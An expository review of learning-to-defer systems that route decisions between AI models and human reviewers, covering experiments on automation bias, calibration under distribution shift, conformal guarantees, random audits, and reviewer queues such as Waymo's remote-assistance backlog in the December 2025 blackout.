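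People were right on 61.9% of images when told only that the model had deferred, and on 58.4% when told nothing about the model. Mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, averaged over whether the prediction was shown. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over whether the deferral was mentioned. The team believes that people inferred from the deferral that an image was difficult and concentrated harder. This is plausible, but the team did not record how long people spent on each image, which would have helped to test it.

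The choice of images exaggerated people's lead over the model. The team chose equal numbers of images that the model had got right and wrong, so the model scored exactly 50%, 12 points below the people who knew only of the deferral. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of deferred images. Adjusting for this mix raises the human score to about 63%, a lead of about 5 points. Because the model deferred less than 1% of images, that lead adds only about 0.05 points to the accuracy of the whole system. The greater benefit was in labour, since the team estimated that reviewing deferred images would take people at most three hours a month, compared with 302 hours for reviewing every image.

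### Showing the model's answer

The lower accuracy with predictions is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, seeing only a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message, while seeing only a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This is partly because people already agreed with most of the model's correct answers but with fewer of its wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change more people's answers. The predictions also had more influence when people were unsure, as they often are about a deferred case.

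Given these two figures, showing the prediction would help on average only if the model were right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%, of the cases shown. The model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred, so showing its predictions would do slightly more harm than good. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the advice would help on average if the AI were right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost more when the AI was wrong, at 9.6 points. A router selects cases on which the model is unusually likely to be wrong, so advice that helps on ordinary cases may do harm on deferred ones.

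Experience gives readers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but how much varies between studies. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers rated brain scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature. The share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers, but did not change among very experienced ones. Each percentage in this second study comes from only 30 ratings.

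Seeing an answer may also stop an overseer from passing the case on to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could see AI answers to difficult questions were less willing to admit ignorance, even when all the answers were wrong. In one experiment with 812 participants, putting money at stake did not restore that willingness. Access to the advice nearly doubled their confidence.

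### When clinicians learn that the model has withheld its opinion

Hiding a doubtful prediction should prevent automation bias, and Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that telling people that the model has deferred might even improve on their unaided judgment. Jabbour and colleagues' results with clinicians were less favourable. They recruited 259 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in nine American states and gave each nine written cases based on real patients. Each patient's breathing problems could come from one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided separately whether to treat each condition.

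Everyone handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's scores for all three conditions and 134 to a version that withheld some scores. In place of a withheld score, the screen stated that the model "defers to you". Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. The team used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, choosing 28 of the 135 predictions, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. The main results concern the treatment decisions for those 28:

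| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly reduced clinicians' accuracy, from 62% to 50%. Withholding those predictions raised it to 55%, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. The team notes that undertreatment may do these patients more harm than overtreatment.

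Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed that it was no such sign. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, so that clinicians gave less thought to the one without a score. Either could make clinicians treat that condition less often. The rate of unneeded treatment stayed about the same as without AI, though one might expect it to fall too. The uncertainty around that rate, from 19% to 68%, is too wide for the study to settle the matter.

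The cases without AI always came first, which also complicates the comparison, because tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, and a gradual change in how participants answered during the survey would also produce that pattern. But in the group that saw wrong predictions, the AI's mistakes are an obvious alternative cause, and a gradual change would not explain why unneeded treatments rose only in that group.

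Experience with AI tools may reduce the harm from deferral. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used AI in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% after deferral, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference formally, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. If experience explains the difference, the harm might fade as clinicians get used to deferral or receive better training.

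Written cases leave out much of what a clinician would do with a deferred patient, such as examining the patient again or ordering another test. They also remove the pressure of a real decision, which could make people either more careful or more reliant on the AI. The selection of predictions was also artificial, because a real router would not have the diagnoses. It would withhold many more correct predictions, and clinicians would lose some useful advice.

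### Why the two experiments differ

Both experiments found that wrong predictions mislead people, but they compared deferral with different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues used work done before any AI had appeared. Bondi and colleagues used images shown without a message, but these were mixed with images that carried messages during a session with a model. Their 58.4% therefore measures how people judge an image without a message while working with a model, which may differ from how they would judge it alone.

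Deferrals also meant different things in the two studies. A person looking at a photograph had one question to answer, and the message contained no hint about the answer. A clinician saw a blank for one condition beside scores for the others, and could infer something from the contrast. Jabbour and colleagues themselves argue that results from tasks with one answer do not carry over directly to tasks with several. Withholding all of a patient's scores when one is doubtful may be safer, but neither team tested this.

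The participants also differed. Online volunteers judging dozens of photographs may not have been giving each one their full attention, so a warning that an image was difficult could make them look harder. Clinicians deciding on a patient's treatment were perhaps already trying hard. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images. Both did better when the message mentioned the deferral, but two people are too few to show whether expertise matters. The team does not expect its specific findings to hold across other data sets and uses.

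### Measuring people in the system they will work in

A deferral can affect later decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The team then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two. Those who rated their own financial skill highest switched 53.3% of the time after earlier abstentions and 38.2% without them. Everyone else switched 68.1% of the time after earlier abstentions and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. All the advice was sound, so the study does not show whether abstention would also make confident people more willing to accept bad advice.

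Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports experiments in which routers deferred a disproportionate share of the rarer category at every level of coverage. An overseer may then see long runs of cases with the same correct answer. People tend to expect answers to vary, so after several cancers in a row, a radiologist might become reluctant to report another. This bias is a hypothesis, and other evidence suggests that people can work well on deferred cases. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew about it.

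These findings affect the choice of h(x). Suppose a model is right on 58% of one kind of treatment decision, and clinicians working alone are right on 62%. A router trained on records of unaided work would defer those decisions. If accuracy after a deferral is 55%, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study, each referral lowers the chance of a correct decision by 3 points instead of raising it by 4. Montreuil and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour.

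*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) connects the problem to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. A designer can measure how deferral affects people's decisions by running a trial with the real deferral message and recording what they decide. The trial should also defer a random sample of the cases the router would normally keep, to show how people decide them when deferred.

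## When conditions change after training

A trial measures people and cases as they are at the time, but a router may keep using those measurements for months or years. The router defers when h(x) − c is greater than m(x), and different kinds of change make different terms wrong.

### Which part of the rule goes wrong

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a different mix of cases | A bank starts taking applications from a new country | m(x) and h(x) are the same for each kind of case, but the router estimates them badly for kinds it rarely saw |
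| Label shift: some answers become more common | A disease spreads | m(x) changes, and usually h(x) |
| Concept shift: the same case now has a different answer | Fraudsters learn to copy honest applications | m(x) and h(x) both change |
| Model update | A developer fine-tunes the model on new data | m(x) changes, and so does the scale of the scores used to estimate it |
| Change of overseers | Staff leave, tire or improve with practice | h(x) changes |

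In theory, covariate shift is the least harmful kind of shift, because a router with accurate estimates for every kind of case would still make the best choice each time. In practice, a real router's estimates are worst for the cases that were rare in training, and those may now be common.

Label shift can do harm without changing how any single case looks. Suppose 1% of the patients in a model's training data had a disease, and the model correctly gives one scan a 2% chance of showing it. If 5% of patients now have the disease, and it looks the same on scans as before, the chance for that scan is now 9.6%. The scan hasn't changed, so the model still gives it 2%. For scans like this one, an answer of "normal" is now right about 90% of the time instead of 98%.

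An improvement can also make the router wrong. Suppose an overseer's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on cases where the model is right 85% of the time. A router that still uses the old figure leaves those cases to the model, so accuracy on them is 5 percentage points lower than if the overseer decided them, ignoring any time or money spent asking.

### Silent and loud failure

Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a week, keeps 800 and is right on 97% of those. A change in conditions can lead to two opposite failures:

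| | Before | Silent failure | Loud failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases kept | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Cases deferred | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| Errors on kept cases | 24 | 120 | 12 |

In the silent failure, the model is wrong more often but just as confident. Errors rise from 24 to 120 a week while the deferral rate stays at 20%, so a manager who watches only the overseers' workload will not notice the increase in errors.

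In the loud failure, the model's confidence drops sharply and deferrals rise from 200 to 600. Errors on the cases it keeps fall to 12 in the table, assuming it is still right on 97% of them. The system is safe as long as the overseers can properly review three times as many cases, and they will notice the change within days. Kelly and colleagues' mammography software failed loudly when it marked two to three times as many women for recall as the first human readers did.

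### How well confidence holds up

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that calibration gets worse when inputs differ from the training data, based on tests with blurred and noisy photographs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, repeated such a test and added tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. The more the photographs differed from the training data, the less well abstention separated easy cases from hard ones.

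In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images, adding simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise at five levels of severity. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This benefit fell to zero as the damage increased, and it became slightly negative for the most overconfident models. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right on only 15% of images, but they were so confident that a router would have sent almost none of them to a person. A person might not do much better on images that are mostly cloud, so deferral could not have prevented all of these errors.

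Recalibrating the models on clean images did not help. The satellite-trained models had a calibration error of 40.0% under medium cloud, and 40.3% after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number. A different type of final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Lehmann and colleagues also found that models trained on satellite images were more overconfident when conditions changed than models trained on everyday photographs. They suggest that the satellite models' internal representations change too little when images are damaged, so the final layer's confidence stays too high. This explanation rests on correlations, and one of the models did not fit it.

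Language models can fail both loudly and silently. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small open models that choose from a list of options. A model with 4 billion parameters was right 91% of the time on familiar tasks, 71% on general exam questions, and 55% when sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The team then fine-tuned and recalibrated the model, and set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the cases it answered. With this threshold, the model failed loudly on the bank messages, declining all of them, but silently on the exam questions, where it answered two thirds and got 16% of those wrong.

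Recalibration was more useful here than in the satellite study. Together with fine-tuning, it reduced the smaller model's average calibration error under shift from 28.9% to 8.7%, although most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact rates may not apply to those. Some evidence suggests that larger models have a similar problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames.

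### What the remedies assume

No method can guarantee accuracy under every possible change. If fraudsters learn to file applications identical to honest ones, nothing in the applications will reveal the fraud. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises the theory: under arbitrary changes, a guarantee needs either an assumption about what stays the same or the freedom not to act on some cases.

Reweighting, which Shimodaira introduced in 2000, assumes that the relation between a case and its correct answer stays the same. Suppose a bank's model is right for 98% of young applicants and 80% of older ones, and 90% of the bank's records concern young applicants. Average accuracy on these records is 96.2%. If half of the new applicants are older, the bank can count each older record 5 times (0.5/0.1) and each young one 0.56 times (0.5/0.9), which gives a corrected estimate of 89%.

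The corrected figure is wrong if accuracy within either group has changed. The method also needs records of every kind of case that now occurs, and the estimate becomes less precise as the weights become more unequal. In this example, 1,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 360 unweighted ones.

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one, even if the model is poor. A router can let the model decide the cases whose set contains a single answer. Suppose a designer has 99 held-out cases and scores how implausible the model found the right answer in each. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A set that includes every answer scoring no higher than the 90th-lowest held-out score therefore contains the right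 answer at least 90% of the time.

The conformal error guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. This condition fails when the data shift. Saeed and colleagues found that conformal sets with a 10% error target missed it in 14 of 27 tests with a small model and 9 of 27 with a larger one.

Part of that failure is unrelated to shift, because the guarantee covers all the sets, not just the cases a router keeps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets lack the right answer, as the guarantee allows. If the router keeps 500 cases whose sets contain one answer, and all 100 misses are among them, it is wrong on 20% of what it keeps. The team also tried thresholds tested directly on the error rate among answered cases. When the score was the model's highest probability, these thresholds missed the 10% target in 15 of 27 tests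 with the small model and 5 of 27 with the larger one. The two main versions that used a score trained to predict errors missed it in 3 to 6 of 27. At a 5% target, the full version of their system could not certify any threshold in most runs, and it declined nearly every case.

A model update can break exchangeability even if the cases stay the same. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned language models on one task after another while keeping the old conformal thresholds. In the worst case, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting level. Across their main tests, that share fell by an average of about 21 percentage points and accuracy by about 5.

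An update can change the set without changing accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, while the set depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose the threshold admits any answer with a probability of at least 10%, and the right answer is in second place with 12%. If an update raises the probability of the top answer, the right one may fall to 4%. The top answer is still wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. But the set now contains only that wrong answer, so a router that would have deferred the case to a human leaves it with the model.

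Shihab and colleagues repaired most of the damage by refitting a separate threshold for each task after every update, using 200 held-out cases per task. In one demanding series, this cut the loss from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single threshold for all the tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it can be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. The repair still depends on the 200 cases resembling the ones now arriving.

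Novelty detection rests on a different assumption, that the cases a model gets wrong look unlike its training data. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, distance from the training data separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and some familiar-looking questions got confident wrong answers. In another test, the team removed the correct option from each list but left the question text unchanged. Every possible answer was then wrong, but the full system still answered about 60% of these questions.

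Distance was much better at detecting that a whole stream of cases had changed. When a new subject replaced the old ones, it raised an alarm in 97% or 98% of simulated streams, after about a dozen cases on average. Distance and confidence almost never detected label shift. Counting how often the model gave each answer detected it in 95% of streams for the small model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams.

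An alarm doesn't show which answers are wrong. When one went off, the team's system switched to a stricter confidence threshold. On the exam questions, this reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. The larger model assigned such high confidence to most of its wrong answers that the stricter threshold didn't remove them.

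### Switching policy for unfamiliar cases

Estimates of whether the model or a given human will be right are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) therefore change the deferral policy when uncertainty is high, and test the idea on fraud detection. Pearson (2024) describes one version in detail in an earlier work with the same title. The system measures how typical an application is of past frauds and of past honest applications. If it is typical of neither, the system sends it straight to the analyst with the best average record, and it uses ordinary learning to defer for all other cases.

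In a test with five synthetic analysts and a 40% deferral rate, Pearson added random noise to 20% of the applications. With heavy noise, the new system's errors produced a loss of 4.83 per 100 cases, where a missed fraud counts as 1. The loss was 5.89 for ordinary learning to defer and 5.75 for a policy that deferred based only on novelty. When the noise affected only numerical details, the new system and ordinary learning to defer had nearly the same loss, 5.06 and 5.07.

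The method assumes that people handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does. This is plausible, but experiments with synthetic analysts can't test it. The heavy noise was also easy to detect, and the system recognised nearly all of the altered applications. A fraudster who copies an honest application would not introduce such noise. A shift can also be deliberate. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to an input can make a router choose the wrong decision-maker or overload one of them.

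### Following overseers who change

If only the overseers change, the designer can update h(x) without changing the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes h depend on time as well as on the case. One version of the paper's router also uses whether the overseer was right on recent deferred cases.

In tests on small photographs, a router that tracked changes in overseers' accuracy over time raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a router that ignored time. The overseers were simulated, with accuracy that rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. In another test, on short posts, one simulated overseer improved with practice, and the router gained 0.9 points by tracking the improvement.

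Most of the router's gain on photographs came from learning when an overseer usually does well, which helps only as long as overseers keep to the same pattern. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when an overseer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added no more than 0.58 points.

A router gets feedback on an overseer only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired overseer, it can't detect that the overseer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

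*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* builds such checks into a router that keeps learning as the set of available experts changes. The router picks an action at random in a small share of cases. The paper proves that over T cases, the router's expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by at most an amount that grows like T^(2/3). The limit on the average excess per case therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

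The guarantee holds however the cases and the available experts change, provided that the chance of each answer depends in one fixed way on everything the system records about the case and the time. The guarantee is relative to a single linear rule used for the whole period, so it is of little use if no such rule performs well throughout.

The method is also hard to use with people for two other reasons. The router needs feedback on whether each of its answers was right, including in cases it did not hand to a human, and in a screening programme that feedback may take years to arrive. The router also picks some actions at random, and because those actions can include giving an answer, some patients would receive a random diagnosis.

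### Random audits of kept cases

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that after a model is released, its confidence is the only available signal of how good its decisions are. That signal is least reliable when the data differ from the training data. A more direct check is to have people review a random sample of the cases the model decided itself, as Nash and colleagues suggested for chest X-rays.

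Suppose reviewers audit 50 of the 800 kept cases each week and raise an alarm if they find at least five errors. At the normal error rate of 3%, they expect 1.5 errors, and chance alone produces five or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. In the silent failure, the error rate is 15% and they expect 7.5 errors, so the alarm goes off in the first week about 89% of the time. A smaller deterioration takes longer to detect:

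| Error rate on kept cases | 50 audits, alarm at 5 errors | 200 audits, alarm at 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 6% | 18% | 54% |
| 15% | 89% | over 99% |

If the error rate merely doubles to 6%, the smaller audit takes between five and six weeks on average to raise an alarm.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who checked only the lowest-confidence cases the model kept could miss a silent failure, because the model makes many of those errors with high confidence. Random audits also supply correct answers from current conditions, which the designer can use to refit a threshold. Four weeks of audits would provide 200 cases, as many as Shihab and colleagues used for each task.

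Audits can detect a problem but correct few of the errors it causes. Fifty audits increase the overseers' workload of 200 deferred cases by a quarter, but catch only about one in sixteen of the errors on cases the model kept. In the first week of the silent failure, about 112 of the 120 errors would still take effect.

The reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose they are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the model. When the model's error rate is 3%, they will disagree with it on 7.7% of cases. An alarm set at five disagreements would go off in about a third of normal weeks. The designer should therefore base the alarm threshold on the usual rate of disagreement, or have a second person review each disagreement. If reviewers and the model make the same mistakes, however, the audit will miss them. To avoid automation bias, reviewers should judge each case before they see the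 model's answer.

Small audits don't work when errors are rare. If screening software is wrong about 1 in 1,000 of the patients it clears, and the rate rises to 5 in 1,000, a sample of 50 cleared patients will contain no errors 78% of the time. To detect that change, the same people who have to read the deferred cases would also have to audit thousands of cleared ones.

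## Limited reviewers: budgets and queues

Audits and deferred cases take up the same reviewers' time. The rule "defer when h(x) − c > m(x)" applies to one case at a time and treats c, the penalty for asking, as fixed. A fixed c is right for a single case, but in a stream of cases each deferral can keep others waiting, so the right value of c depends on how many cases the router has already sent to reviewers.

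### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Suppose a review desk can clear 60 cases an hour on average. Cases arrive independently of one another, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour).

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of cases waiting or under review |
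|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 59 |
| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A queue forms even at 50 arrivals an hour because random arrivals cluster, and reviewers can't use a quiet ten minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

Going from 58 to 59 arrivals an hour doubles the mean time a case spends in the system, from half an hour to an hour. The additional case spends an hour there, and each of the other 58 spends half an hour longer than before. One more referral an hour therefore adds 30 hours of delay for every hour of operation. A router that counts only the delay to the case it is referring leaves out 29 of those hours.

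The formula also assumes that arrivals are independent, but a common cause can make them bunch. If a desk that can review 60 cases an hour and normally receives 50 gets 150 in one hour, about 90 are left over. Once arrivals return to normal, the desk has ten spare reviews an hour, so it needs about nine hours to catch up.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This is closer to an approval request than to full deferral, but it also takes up human time. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that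 day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and slow replies sometimes added to the congestion.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some of those stops may not have been caused by unanswered requests. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the same surge for slow answers on its hotline for first responders.

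Each request may have been reasonable by itself. On an ordinary day, cars request checks at junctions for mostly unrelated reasons, so the requests come in at scattered times. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request a check on the same afternoon. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". The cars will then send fewer requests for human help during outages, when requests would otherwise pile up. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so safety will depend on how well the cars judge these junctions on their own. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

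Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman said it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. It paused service that evening. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of stopped robotaxis blocking the roads.

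In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that companies in this industry may also lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. Poor sorting can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent time on a car that couldn't move until another one did. Smith also raises other possible explanations, such as a loss of wireless communication. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload but doesn't show whether poor sorting made it worse.

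### Sharing out a batch of cases

A hard limit on each reviewer's workload prevents this kind of pile-up. Alves and colleagues built such limits into DeCCaF, their system for assigning fraud cases. It divides cases into batches, such as one day's applications, because a team can be within its limit over a month and still be overloaded on a single day. For each batch, the bank specifies how many cases each analyst can take. If an analyst has a day off, the bank sets that number to zero without retraining anything.

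Let p(i, j) be the estimated chance that decision-maker j is right on case i, where j can be the model or any of the analysts. Let a(i, j) be 1 if j gets case i and 0 otherwise. DeCCaF chooses the values of a to maximise

the sum over all i and j of p(i, j) × a(i, j),

on condition that every case has exactly one decision-maker and every analyst gets the agreed number of cases. A designer can also treat that number as a maximum. To allow for unequal errors, the system gives costlier cases more weight when it learns to estimate p.

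Working through the whole batch at once can give a different answer from taking the cases in turn. Suppose two analysts each have time for one case:

| | Analyst P's chance of being right | Analyst Q's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A router that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to P, the better analyst, which leaves Q with case 2. The expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving case 1 to Q and case 2 to P raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. P is better at both cases, but by only 0.05 on case 1 compared with 0.30 on case 2, so P's limited time is more useful on case 2.

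With many cases and ten decision-makers, there are far too many possible assignments to check one by one. Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

In their tests, a first model flagged suspicious bank account applications, and DeCCaF then divided the alerts between a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. Each got roughly a tenth. With the team's main cost ratio, the errors had these costs per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1:

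| Method | Stricter flagging (fewer alerts) | Looser flagging (more alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Highest-scoring analyst with time left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

With looser flagging, picking the best available analyst one case at a time did no better than assigning cases at random. The team also varied the cost ratio, giving six scenarios in all. DeCCaF beat the one-at-a-time method in five of them, and in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from optimising over the batch, because the two methods also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently. The tests limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts, though software could handle any number.

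Because a system like this may give the hardest cases to the best analysts, Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so a bank can compare its staff fairly.

DeCCaF needs the whole batch before it can assign anything, which suits a bank that decides applications daily but not a car at a junction. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, assign cases one at a time. They proved that if each person or model should get a fixed share of cases in the long run, the best rule gives each one its own constant, subtracts it from that person's or model's chance of being right, and picks the highest result. Economists call this constant a shadow price, meaning the value of the capacity that a case uses up.

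Nobody knows the right penalty for assigning a case to an overseer in advance, so the router estimates it from a running count. If an overseer's share is 10%, the count rises by 0.9 whenever the overseer gets a case and falls by 0.1 whenever someone else does, but never below zero. The penalty is the count multiplied by a small number, η. A smaller η brings accuracy closer to the best possible, but lets the overseer exceed the agreed share by more before the penalty takes effect. The count tracks how many cases the router has assigned, not how many are still waiting, so the penalty doesn't change if the overseer falls behind.

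### Deferring less when the queue is long

Saketos and colleagues base the price on the actual queue. Let e be the loss from a wrong answer by the model, and let M(b) be the marginal cost of deferring one more case when b are already waiting. The best rule is to defer when

e × (1 − m(x)) > M(b).

The left side is the expected loss from letting the model answer. The right side is the fee for a review plus all the extra waiting the new case will cause.

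Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a review costs 0.4, and each period of waiting costs 0.3 per case. The reviewer finishes a case in half of all periods, so a case with b others ahead of it stays for an average of 2 × (b + 1) periods. If no more cases arrive, the marginal cost is 0.4 + 0.6 × (b + 1):

| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
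|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.30 |

If an error carries a loss of 10, a model with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2. The router should defer that case if the queue is empty and deferring carries a loss of 1, but keep it if five cases are waiting and deferring carries a loss of 4. If the model has a 0.5 chance of being right, its expected loss is 5, so the router should defer the case even with five waiting.

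In a continuing stream, the marginal cost is higher because the new case also delays later ones. Saketos and colleagues compute this cost by working backwards from the last round, where the only remaining cost is that of clearing the queue. They then find the best decision for each possible backlog in the round before, and repeat this step back to the first round.

Even a good rule can't make up for having too few reviewers. When reviewers are slow, this rule leaves the model with cases it often gets wrong. In one of the team's simulations, reviewers finished a case in only 20% of rounds, and the router deferred only when the model's accuracy was below a threshold that averaged 27%. The system was right 77% of the time. When reviewers finished a case in every round, the threshold was 87.5% and the system was right 99% of the time.

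Routers that ignore the queue do much worse. In a test on medical exam questions with the same slow reviewers, they kept the queue full in 41% to 56% of rounds. Their excess loss, measured against the best policy, was more than 200 times that of the team's best queue-aware router. When reviewers could keep up with every case, otherwise identical routers did equally well with and without queue awareness.

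On social media, a late review may be useless even if it is correct. Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, the AI immediately leaves a post up or takes it down, and that decision stands until a reviewer gets to it. People view each post only for a limited time. The router sends a post for review if

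β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of similar posts already waiting,

where r is the expected loss per period from leaving the AI's decision alone, ℓ is the number of periods for which people view the post, and β is a constant that the designer sets. With β = 0.05, r = 0.2 and ℓ = 400, the left side is 4, so the router sends the post if at most four similar ones are waiting. If people will view it for only 40 periods, the left side is 0.4, and the router sends it only if none are.

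Lykouris and Weng show why a platform shouldn't send every post to human review. Suppose one post arrives every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average, taking the oldest first. The queue keeps growing, and eventually the reviewers only reach posts that people have stopped viewing, so the platform does no better than it would with no reviewers. If it had sent only half of the posts, most of those reviews could have come in time.

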